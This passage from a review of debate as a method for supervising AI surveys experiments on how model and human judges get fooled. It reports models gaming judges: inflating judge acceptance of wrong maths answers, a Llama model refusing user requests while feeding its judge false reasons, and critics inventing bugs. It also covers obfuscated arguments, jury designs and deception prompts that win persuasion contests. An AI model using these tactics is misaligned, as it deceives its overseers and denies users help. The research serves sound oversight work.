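Rhetoric was a minor cause of error in an earlier experiment with human debaters. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) labelled the causes of each wrong judgment, sometimes more than one. The judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of these debates, ended the debate after only one round in 25%, misread the question in 17%, and was swayed by rhetoric or style in 8%. These figures show how judges fail when nobody has optimised debaters against them. A trained debater might learn to make the honest side's best argument easier to miss.

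People may also trust an AI system because they know it is usually right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. The participants read GPT-4's answers and then researched the questions online. They became more confident in the answers even when they were wrong. Half of the participants also received research guidance from the same model, but the guidance gave them no overall advantage.

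In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues found that participants who could question a language model were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75%. Participants who also read a short argument for each answer reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. The researchers did not test multi-turn debates or train a model to exploit people's trust.

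Carro and colleagues give a more favourable picture of people's ability to revise their beliefs. Their study had 507 human participants across five conditions, and about half in each started with the wrong general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy by 16 points, while consultancy did not raise it. But the debate group started at 41.3% and the consultancy group at 51.3%, so the debate group had more room to improve, and it finished only about nine points ahead.

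The two experiments' results are compatible. Carro and colleagues measured whether an ordinary debate helps people, while Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues measured what happens when one side adds manipulative rhetoric that the other side cannot answer. A debate can make people more accurate on average and still leave openings for a dishonest debater. Neither experiment shows how large those openings would become if debaters were trained to find them.

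### What misleads a model judge

When Carro and colleagues did not alter the model judges' beliefs, debate significantly improved only GPT-5.2's accuracy. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what it would have scored by guessing.

Some of the judge models were also instructed to start from a correct or a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate then made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate if its belief was correct (91.4% to 93.4%) and less accurate if its belief was mistaken (13.1% to 8.1%). Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% when its belief was mistaken, so it at least sometimes abandoned that belief. A debater who knew Claude Sonnet 4's belief might win by agreeing with it, but the debaters in this study did not know what the judges believed.

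Explanations can also mislead model judges. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that model judges accept more wrong answers to questions about images when the answers come with an explanation. Telling ten such judges to decide conservatively increased their rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and telling them to answer the question themselves first increased it by 13%. The effects varied between judges. The study did not train a model to exploit this weakness, so it shows only that the weakness exists.

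Elasky and colleagues found that judges also leaned toward accepting wrong answers in debates between untrained models. In five sets of debates, between 67% and 100% of the judge's errors were wrong answers it accepted. Random errors could also split unevenly, depending on how often the generator is wrong, but the transcripts showed judges accepting a plausible story. Training can reverse this leaning. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, a critic trained to attack every solution made the judge reject more and more correct ones.

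A judge may also fail after a debater has pointed out the error. Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates from their 2024 experiment that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged incorrectly. Twelve were about logic problems, and in eleven of those the judge made a logical error. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use this. The other twelve were about common misconceptions. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing an interpretation that suited its answer. In two others, it drew an inattentive judge towards an incomplete part of the question.

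### What training found without an opponent

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts. The model wrote several answers to each school mathematics problem, judged them without an answer key, and learned to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Zhou calls this self-play, but no second model criticised the answers. The required answer format suppressed the model's reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many errors for training to affect.

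The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the same algorithm and data but rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's verdicts did not become inflated and accuracy rose slightly, which shows that the judge's reward caused the problem.

The room for this kind of failure depends on how often the model is wrong. Let *a* be answer accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and *m* the share of right answers that it rejects. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy is

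(1 − a)f − am,

which can never exceed 1 − a. At an accuracy of 20%, the gap could therefore reach 80 points, and it reached 74. When the model could reason at length, its accuracy before training was 84% and the gap was only 9 points. A model that is already right on most questions has few wrong answers to make convincing.

Zhou then showed the answers to judges that had played no part in the training.

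| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |

Judges from other developers thus made the same errors. The wrong answers that fooled the training judge were shorter than before and neatly organised, but their arithmetic was wrong. In a repeat with Gemma 3 12B as both model and judge, the problem developed in three of five training runs, so training doesn't always lead the model to find the weakness.

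Zhou attributes the judge's failure to seeing an answer before working out its own. Qwen3-4B still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the solution and reject it if uncertain, but only 1% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two. Training with rewards from a version of this judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer prevented the failure from developing.

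This remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem, and Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of these problems. On programming tasks, a smaller judge whose own solutions were mostly wrong became slightly easier to fool when it had to commit to an answer first. The remedy is therefore least useful on the questions debate is supposed to help with, which are those the judge cannot answer alone.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied requests with no single correct answer, such as writing an essay. They treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard and trained smaller judges to imitate them. They then used those judges to train other models. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before giving a score, and others gave a score immediately.

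Models trained with the immediate judges earned nearly perfect rewards, but the large model's scores for them eventually fell. A larger immediate judge delayed the drop but didn't prevent it. With the reasoning judges, the large model's scores kept rising, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that a version of Llama 3.1 8B had learned to decline users' requests and give the judge false reasons to approve of the refusals. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark. The small model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in that benchmark's creative writing category.

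The strategy still worked after the researchers rewrote the large model's instructions to target it. Their initial tests of the judges had given little warning, since a test on ordinary outputs can't reveal an error that only unusual outputs trigger. On a fixed set of outputs, an immediate judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with the large model slightly more than a reasoning judge with 4 billion did, yet the two judges had very different effects in training.

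In both studies, models discovered errors during training that nobody had pointed out to them. Zhou also cites a 2025 paper by Wen and colleagues, who found that ordinary training from human feedback teaches models to mislead human evaluators. None of these experiments rewarded an opponent for exposing the deception, and Zhou describes debate as a distinct mechanism. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic in 2026, the generator stopped impersonating the judge, but the critic learned to exploit the judge by nitpicking.

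### Would a jury help?

Replacing one judge with several is an obvious remedy, but it works only as far as the judges make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives the relevant formula. If K judges each err with probability ε, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of judges who err on a question has variance

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

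For seven judges who each err 20% of the time, the variance in the share of wrong votes is 0.023 if their errors are independent. The share then usually stays close to 20%, and the majority is usually right. If their errors are perfectly correlated, the variance is 0.16, the same as for one judge, because they are either all right or all wrong. In *SLMJury*, the best three-judge jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, because the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes.

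In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue for using juries in debate. Recursive debates break a question into smaller ones until the judge can settle one of them. According to Carro and colleagues' account of the argument, systematic errors in those verdicts could let dishonest debaters win. A diverse jury might prevent this, because a debater would have to find an argument that fools several judges with different weaknesses. But if the jurors share a bias, voting doesn't remove the error, even with more jurors.

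Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. When they combined people's verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident people raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any method. Discussion among the participants after the debate made almost no difference. In this experiment, verdicts from people who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts. But if juries became common, training could reward debaters for making people confidently wrong.

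Voting did not make juries of language models significantly more accurate, and seven judges were no better than three. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion improved accuracy only in panels of seven that mixed models, from 58.3% to 64.3%.

The discussions also gave some sign that wrong positions can be more persuasive when all the judges are copies of one model. Carro and colleagues counted how many of the judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during the discussion.

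| Panel | Judges with a correct starting belief who gave up the right answer | Judges with a mistaken starting belief who adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, judges with correct beliefs abandoned them more often than judges with mistaken beliefs did, even though in the panels of three they had been more confident before the discussion. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But the judges were instructed to hold their starting beliefs, and those with mistaken beliefs may have followed their instructions more persistently. The difference between uniform and mixed panels was statistically clear only with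 seven judges. The judges in the mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the benefit may not have come from using different models.

An opponent may prevent some of the same judging errors as a jury. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* revisits the 2018 game in which a judge sees only part of an image. As the players became more capable, a fixed judge became less accurate with consultancy but not with debate. However, debate was barely better than combining the same judge's verdicts on random parts of the image. The post concludes that the opponent mostly limited reward hacking and did little to help the judge follow a chain of argument.

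Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider it crucial for a jury to withstand the worst claims that debaters could steer towards. The debaters in Carro's experiment argued for fixed statements, so the results describe juries facing typical claims. Zhou came closer to the worst case by training a model to give answers that three judges from different developers would all accept. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge, which took no part in the training, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

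## Can a debater win with an argument whose flaw nobody can find?

A debater can in principle win with an obfuscated argument, which is one whose error neither debater can locate. Such an argument can mislead even a judge who never misjudges a step. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem in 2020, after running debates between people and fixing several simpler problems by changing the rules. Theorists have since designed debates in which obfuscated arguments no longer help a debater win, but these designs also reject some true arguments. No published experiment appears to show a trained model producing an obfuscated argument.

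### Physics debates between people

*Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in late 2019. People who understood a physics problem stood in for very capable models, and people who knew less physics judged the debates. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but confuse most readers. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. In each debate, one debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

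In the first debates, the two sides exchanged short messages. These debates didn't work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. They also broke problems down in a misleading way, then made claims that were each true but together suggested the wrong answer.

The researchers therefore gave the debates a structure. Each debater supports an answer with a few short claims and objects to the other side's claims. The debate then moves to one disputed claim, which both sides break down in the same way. The judge decides the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano add a rule against misleading framing that lets the debaters also dispute, in every round, which answer the claims support.

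### Cross-examination and other rules

The new structure made ambiguity a bigger problem, because debaters had only 250 characters for an argument and the judge concentrated on the last round. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean only the ice, which does displace more water but doesn't make it spill over, or the ice and the air together, which don't displace more water. The debater could switch to whichever meaning suited the part under attack.

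Cross-examination prevents this. The honest debater questions a copy of its opponent, saved at the moment the opponent made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it consistently gives one meaning, the honest debater attacks the part of the argument that fails under that meaning. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Human debaters can't be copied, so when an answer surprised a debater's opponent, the two went back to the original statement and replayed the debate from there.

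For debaters with unlimited computing power, cross-examination also extends the 2018 guarantee from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is probably larger than PSPACE, and it includes problems whose solutions are far too long for a judge to read.

Another rule stops dishonest debaters from returning to the same irrelevant question until time runs out, by making a debater give up a little of its score to choose where the debate goes next. Barnes explained in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times, expose the mistake and win the points back, while a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument loses points without finding a mistake.

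Barnes and Christiano also had to change the scoring for uncertain claims. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers the estimate that turns out closer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They replaced this with a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes. If the score is, for example, the natural logarithm of the probability a debater gave to what turned out to be true, the honest debater scores higher on average (−0.098 versus −0.184).

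### A thousand steps with one error

These rules help an honest debater who knows where the opponent's argument goes wrong, but Barnes found a case where she didn't know. She was playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She believed that without friction both had to squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side, however, could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

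A larger example shows why this is hard to fix. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must be sound, and each looks 99.9% likely to be sound. If these probabilities are independent, the whole argument is sound with probability

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

An honest debater can therefore doubt the conclusion, but can only say that any particular step is probably fine. Suppose exactly one of the argument's 1,000 steps is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it, and would have to check 500 for an even chance. Narrowing the dispute doesn't help either. If the honest debater has to guess which half of the argument contains the error, then which quarter, and so on, it must guess correctly about ten times in a row, and the chance of that is about one in a thousand.

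If the judge rejected every argument like this, it would also reject sound ones. An honest argument may also have 1,000 steps, all correct, and a dishonest opponent can claim that there must be an error somewhere. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, an opponent who can't identify a flaw, and individual steps that nearly always pass inspection, so accepting every argument that nobody has refuted would mean accepting false ones too.

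The flaw is hard to find because the argument is fragile as well as long. If 100 of the 1,000 steps had to be wrong before the conclusion failed, a judge checking ten at random would find a wrong one about 65% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments about physics could be fragile too. They published two partial examples, each of which had around 30 claims even with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable.

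### Why the dishonest debater needn't know where the error is

A debater can build such an argument without knowing which step is false. Barnes and Christiano show how with an example from formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim, F. It chooses some statement A that neither side can settle and that has a 50% chance of being true. It then asserts:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

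Together these imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them must be false. If A is false, the first is false. If A is true, the second is false, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. Nobody can tell which one is false without determining whether A is true.

The debater can split each of these assertions again. To defend any claim P, it picks another unsettled statement B and asserts "if B, then P" and "if that conditional is true, then P is true". Both assertions are true if P is true, but if P is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 assertions, exactly one of which is false, so each has a 99.9% chance of being true. The debater only has to write out the few that the debate reaches.

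In ordinary language the method is looser. The debater picks a related claim that is strong enough to support its answer, would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After repeating this several times, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to make its answer easy to defend.

Barnes and Christiano give another example using RSA-2048, a large number that is the product of two primes. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. A quick test shows that RSA-2048 isn't prime, so the honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because an honest debater could explain that factoring is much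 harder than checking the proof behind the test. They think the physics arguments are harder to tell from honest ones.

Their evidence for this was informal. They believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the tactic works. The tactic's value was also less clear in debates without a fixed structure, because a dishonest debater could already use evasion and ambiguity there.

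### When the critic can name the step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids the problem by making the generator write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. The critic points to one bad step, and the judge checks only that. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a drawback of this approach, which is that a model may reach an answer by shortcuts that people can't follow, so the version they can judge may be far longer.

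Suppose a generator's reasoning has 1,000 steps, and explaining each one to a person takes another 1,000. The full explanation has a million steps. If the critic can pick the one step that needs explaining, the generator writes only 2,000. But if the critic can't tell which step is wrong, the generator may have to explain all of them, which takes the full million.

One approach discussed in the post is to let the critic set related problems built around answers that only it knows. In the dispute about RSA-2048, for instance, the critic could multiply two large primes and ask the generator to factor the result. If the generator failed, the judge would have less reason to trust its claims about where factors lie. According to the post, this approach works in some cases and fails in others.

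### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed another solution in 2025, in which the critic no longer has to find the flaw. It only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a corrected version. The generator, Alice, is now called the prover and the critic, Bob, the estimator. The debate works roughly as follows:

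1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward, which on average is larger the more probable Bob considers her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the truth of the others.
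4. A program draws true or false for each subclaim according to Bob's probabilities and works out what the draw implies for the original claim. On average, Alice gains if Bob's new estimates imply that his old one was wrong in the direction she predicted, and loses if they imply the opposite.
5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. After the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining subclaim is true. Alice gains or loses by comparison with Bob's probability for it.

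Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's. The reward or penalty in each of steps 4 and 6 is

weight × direction × (new value − Bob's earlier probability),

where the direction is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The weight increases from round to round.

Consider the 1,000-step argument again, simplified to a single round and with a weight of 1. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. Bob gives the conclusion a probability of zero, so Alice earns nothing at the start. He then says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This agrees with his first estimate, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. Finally, she picks a step and says that Bob's 99.9% is too low. If the judge finds the step sound, she gains 0.001, and if not, she loses 0.999. Her average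 gain is

0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.

Saying "too high" reverses the signs, and the average is still zero. In the older kind of debate, Bob would have had to pick the bad step and would almost always have lost.

In the real protocol, Alice would have to divide the steps over several rounds, because the bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. Going from five subclaims to ten multiplies this factor by about 33,000.

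The rules also have to protect an honest Alice from a Bob who denies everything. Her best strategy is to keep choosing the subclaim that Bob has misjudged most. Bob must then either persist until the judge contradicts him or correct himself and be penalized for the inconsistency. Because the weights increase, Alice gains more when he is caught than she lost earlier.

### The stability assumption

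That protection fails if tiny errors in the subclaims can overturn the conclusion. Even if all 1,000 steps are sound, Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 99.9% probability of being true. He has then denied a true conclusion, but he is off by only 0.1 percentage points on whichever step Alice picks.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that an honest Alice can make a stable argument. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed and preferably small number. They give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all studies, would have to be wrong. An error probability of 1/4 for each favourable study can therefore make the majority verdict certainly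 wrong, so ρ is 4. In the 1,000-step argument, an error probability of 0.001 per step can make the conclusion certainly wrong, so ρ is 1,000.

If Alice is honest and correct and her argument is stable, she earns at least (1/ρ)^(d+1) on average, where d is the number of levels in the debate. If she lies, Bob has a strategy that brings her average reward for wrong answers close to zero. Without stability, the protocol still discourages lies, but it also rejects true answers that Alice can support only with fragile arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this caution reasonable when every step depends on imprecise human judgement. They suggest checking mathematical proofs by computer instead, because such proofs are often fragile.

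The first version of the proof contained an error because it defined stability using each subclaim's conditional probability given the others. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability.

Li and colleagues later let Bob object directly to fragility. In their example, Alice says that most papers in a field support her claim. If she says that 50 out of 99 do, Bob can win by pointing out that one mistaken paper would reverse the majority. If she says that two-thirds do when at most half do, she must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers she counts as favourable. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because picking one of her favourable papers at random gives him about a 25% chance of catching the lie.

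If every paper's claim needs the same treatment and the debate has three levels, his chance of catching Alice is (1/4)³, or one in 64. About 190 repetitions would give him a 95% chance of catching her at least once, whereas checking everything would mean examining 99³ claims, nearly a million. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the prover-estimator guarantee holds only on average across questions. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it uses the judge only as a source of verdicts. Doing so would require assumptions about how the judge reaches those verdicts.

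### What Barnes still wanted to see

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the original version of the protocol online. Barnes praised the mathematics in a comment, but she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. Jacob Pfau asked why not, since the protocol seemed to leave only the difficulty of getting true arguments accepted. She replied that this had always been the difficulty, because a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes wanted a way to accept the honest arguments among them, and she didn't think the protocol solved her original examples.

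She saw two grounds for hope. The first was that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. She conceded that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. The second was that a better protocol might detect whether the debaters could find a flaw if there were one.

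Irving agreed that researchers needed more evidence and thought most later experiments on supervising models had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted experiments that test whether well-informed, trained judges who engage deeply with each question reach the right answer "with very high reliability". Researchers who only want a statistically significant improvement over a baseline need many examples, so each one gets little effort and only shallow treatment. Irving said he had recently made the same point about high standards to Pfau. The 77% accuracy that Arnesen and colleagues measured would count as a failure against the 90% target of the physics debates.

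Pfau suggested testing how often debaters can find stable arguments. The debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem, while the judge would see only a question about it, such as whether the proof uses a particular other theorem. A dishonest debater could describe a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics wouldn't show which debater is honest. The honest debater would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use, and it isn't clear what independent evidence could support that argument.

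Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the 1,000-step example, she could pick the false step, say Bob's 99.9% was too high, and gain 0.999. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have the same knowledge, as copies of one model would. He accepted that the guarantee wouldn't hold if Alice were a stronger or very different model.

### Has any trained model done it?

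The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it doesn't give a way to train him. It constructs the strategy by repeatedly correcting Bob's probabilities against the true answers, which nobody would have in practice.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report what they call the first full attempt to train models with this protocol. They had Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters debate questions about the QuALITY stories, with stronger models standing in for the human judge. They trained Alice with rewards, but they trained Bob to match the stronger models' verdicts instead of giving him the negative of Alice's reward.

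Neither debater learned much. In the runs with the smallest model, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice's behaviour barely changed even though her rewards were mostly negative. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, her subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and Bob gave probabilities near 50% even though he could read the story. Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't match what models learn in practice. Weak models and short training could equally explain the failure, since an Alice who can't write coherent subclaims is unlikely to learn to obfuscate. Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow and didn't measure obfuscation.

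The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026 used cruder tactics. They bluffed and invented quotations, which anyone could expose by rereading the solution. To demonstrate obfuscation, an experiment would have to show that an opponent with the same knowledge can tell that the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think training is likely to lead to such arguments in some settings, because people used them in the human debates. But Barnes and her colleagues composed and assessed many of those arguments themselves, so the debates show that people can design the tactic, not that a model would discover it from reward.

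## Does training favour finding faults over building a position?

In debate between a generator and a critic, training rewards the generator for solutions and the critic for objections. It doesn't reward either for turning an objection into a better answer. No published study appears to have measured whether models trained to win debates get better or worse at this.

A critic may win by attacking a real weakness, inventing a fault or exaggerating a small one. Even a sound objection can leave the judge without an answer if the critic offers nothing better. Moulton made a similar complaint about counterexamples.

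### What each player gains

In the mathematics training by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that went against the generator's answer, so the judge never voted separately on a solution the critic wrote. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this affects the critic.

| Generator's solution | What the critic writes | Votes for the solution | Critic's reward |
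|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Identifies the faulty step | 2 of 8 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | Identifies the faulty step and solves the problem | 2 of 8 | 0.75 |
| Right | Agrees | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Right | Agrees and offers a clearer proof | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Right | Inflates a small gap | 6 of 8 | 0.25 |

Solving the problem could still help the critic indirectly if a correct solution led the judge to cast more votes that the generator was wrong. But a solution would use up the critic's limited words, and in the main experiment the generator had no turn left to use it.

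The generator has to construct something, but it gains by constructing what will survive an attack. Arcadia Alignment describes its ideal strategy as choosing the answer a that achieves

max over a of [min over c of J(a, c)],

where J(a, c) is the judge's score for the answer after reading critique c. Suppose the judge would accept a short, elegant proof 95% of the time without a critic, but only 60% of the time after the strongest critique. A longer proof that justifies every step would get 85% and 80%. Adding a critic then makes the longer proof the better choice. In mathematics this is mostly an improvement, because errors often hide in skipped steps and the generator still has to commit to an answer. On an open question, the text that best survives criticism might be one that claims very little.

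Inventing faults can also hurt the critic. Arcadia Alignment's critics couldn't reason privately, so they often announced several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had become suspicious. The group also found that the generator's selected answers were about as accurate with an ordinary critique from a prompted model as with critiques selected for being the most damaging, although the experiment covered only 28 questions and couldn't have detected a small effect.

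### Competing to win or cooperating to be right

Only one published experiment appears to compare a competitive objective with a cooperative one under the same debate rules. Reedi and colleagues ran it in 2025 for *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*. They evolved the prompts that told debaters how to argue, without training any weights.

The researchers began with 35 prompts, five in each of seven families: rationality, social proof, authority, liking, emotional appeal, deception and inept persuasion. For example, one rationality prompt told the debater to use logical deduction, and one deception prompt read "You lie". The prompts competed in a tournament in each of 20 generations. The researchers discarded the lower-rated half of each family, and a language model wrote variants of the survivors. For inept persuasion, they discarded the higher-rated half instead, to check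 that selection was working. The debates were about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read, and versions of Qwen 2.5 did all the arguing, judging and rewriting.

In the competitive condition, a prompt's rating depended on how often it won. In the cooperative condition, the researchers rated pairs of prompts by how often the judge reached the correct answer. They used the Elo formula again, with the question's difficulty in place of the opponent.

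The study then compared judge accuracy on the questions used to select prompts with accuracy on new questions. A large drop suggests that the prompts had adapted to particular questions. With the smallest model and three selection questions, accuracy on new questions was 11.67 percentage points lower after cooperative selection and 2.27 points higher after competitive selection. This difference of 13.94 points was the largest in the study. Competition did better on this measure in ten of twelve combinations of model size and number of questions, and it often matched or exceeded cooperation's accuracy on new questions.

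The largest differences came from very small sets of questions. With 100 questions, accuracy changed by less than three points in every condition, and competition's biggest advantage was 3.18 points. Counting higher accuracy on new questions as better generalisation is also odd, because the new questions may have been easier. If methods are judged by how little their accuracy changes in either direction, competition does better in nine of the twelve combinations.

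Reedi and colleagues changed both the objective and the instructions to the model that rewrote the prompts, although they describe the experiment as changing only the objective. They asked that model for more persuasive prompts in one condition and more truth-seeking ones in the other. In both conditions, the debaters had to defend opposite answers, so even a cooperating pair couldn't agree on an answer or build one together. The experiment therefore compares two ways of rewarding advocates rather than comparing advocacy with joint construction.

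The families offer some evidence about which tactics win. Rationality led for most of one run with the smallest model and 100 questions, but deception overtook it in the last two generations. Deceptive prompts also became more elaborate. In a lineage that Reedi and colleagues reproduce, long instructions to pose as the leading authority and claim broad agreement among experts replaced most of the short ones.

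Two generations of one run are too few to show whether deception would have kept its lead. In another run, prompts with higher ratings also made the judge more accurate (correlation 0.89), though the deliberately inept prompts at the bottom of the scale probably strengthened that correlation. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't optimise for persuasion alone because doing so can encourage deception.

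### Critics that invent bugs

Critics also invent faults when their training doesn't reward them for defeating a generator. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's CriticGPT, an early critic model, to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. Its reward came from a model trained to predict how highly human contractors would rate a critique. The contractors had instructions to prefer accurate, thorough and concise critiques that avoided nitpicking.

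Contractors can struggle to tell whether an obscure complaint is valid, so the researchers had each contractor insert a subtle bug into the code and explain it before ranking several critiques of the altered code. The contractor therefore knew at least one fault that a good critique should mention. Critics trained without these inserted bugs performed much worse. The researchers suspect this was because contractors agreed less about which critiques were good.

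CriticGPT found many real faults. It caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience who spent about 50 minutes on each review. On naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second contractor agreed 24% of the time that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the supposedly flawless answers.

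But CriticGPT also invented bugs and nitpicked much more often than people did, although less often than ChatGPT. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug and more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues let users adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + k × number of passages criticised.

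A larger k favours longer lists of faults. The researchers didn't know which value of k would be best for training another model. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones, mainly because they could delete its bad comments.

These results make it harder to blame competition for every invented fault in debate. A model asked to find problems will report some that don't exist, even if its raters penalise it for them. Debate training removes that penalty and leaves only the judge's scepticism to discourage invented faults.

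CriticGPT sometimes suggested repairs too. In one example, it pointed out an insecure check on a file's location and recommended a safer function. Contractors scored critiques for thoroughness, false claims and general helpfulness, but they didn't separately score whether a critique would improve the code. The study therefore can't show whether training made constructive advice more common.

### Checking that a fault exists

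A critic can reach the right verdict for an invented reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this problem when they trained a verifier to assess mathematical proofs. The verifier listed any problems it found and gave the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had already scored the same proofs. If the verifier's score was s′ and the experts' was s, the verifier earned

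1 − |s′ − s|.

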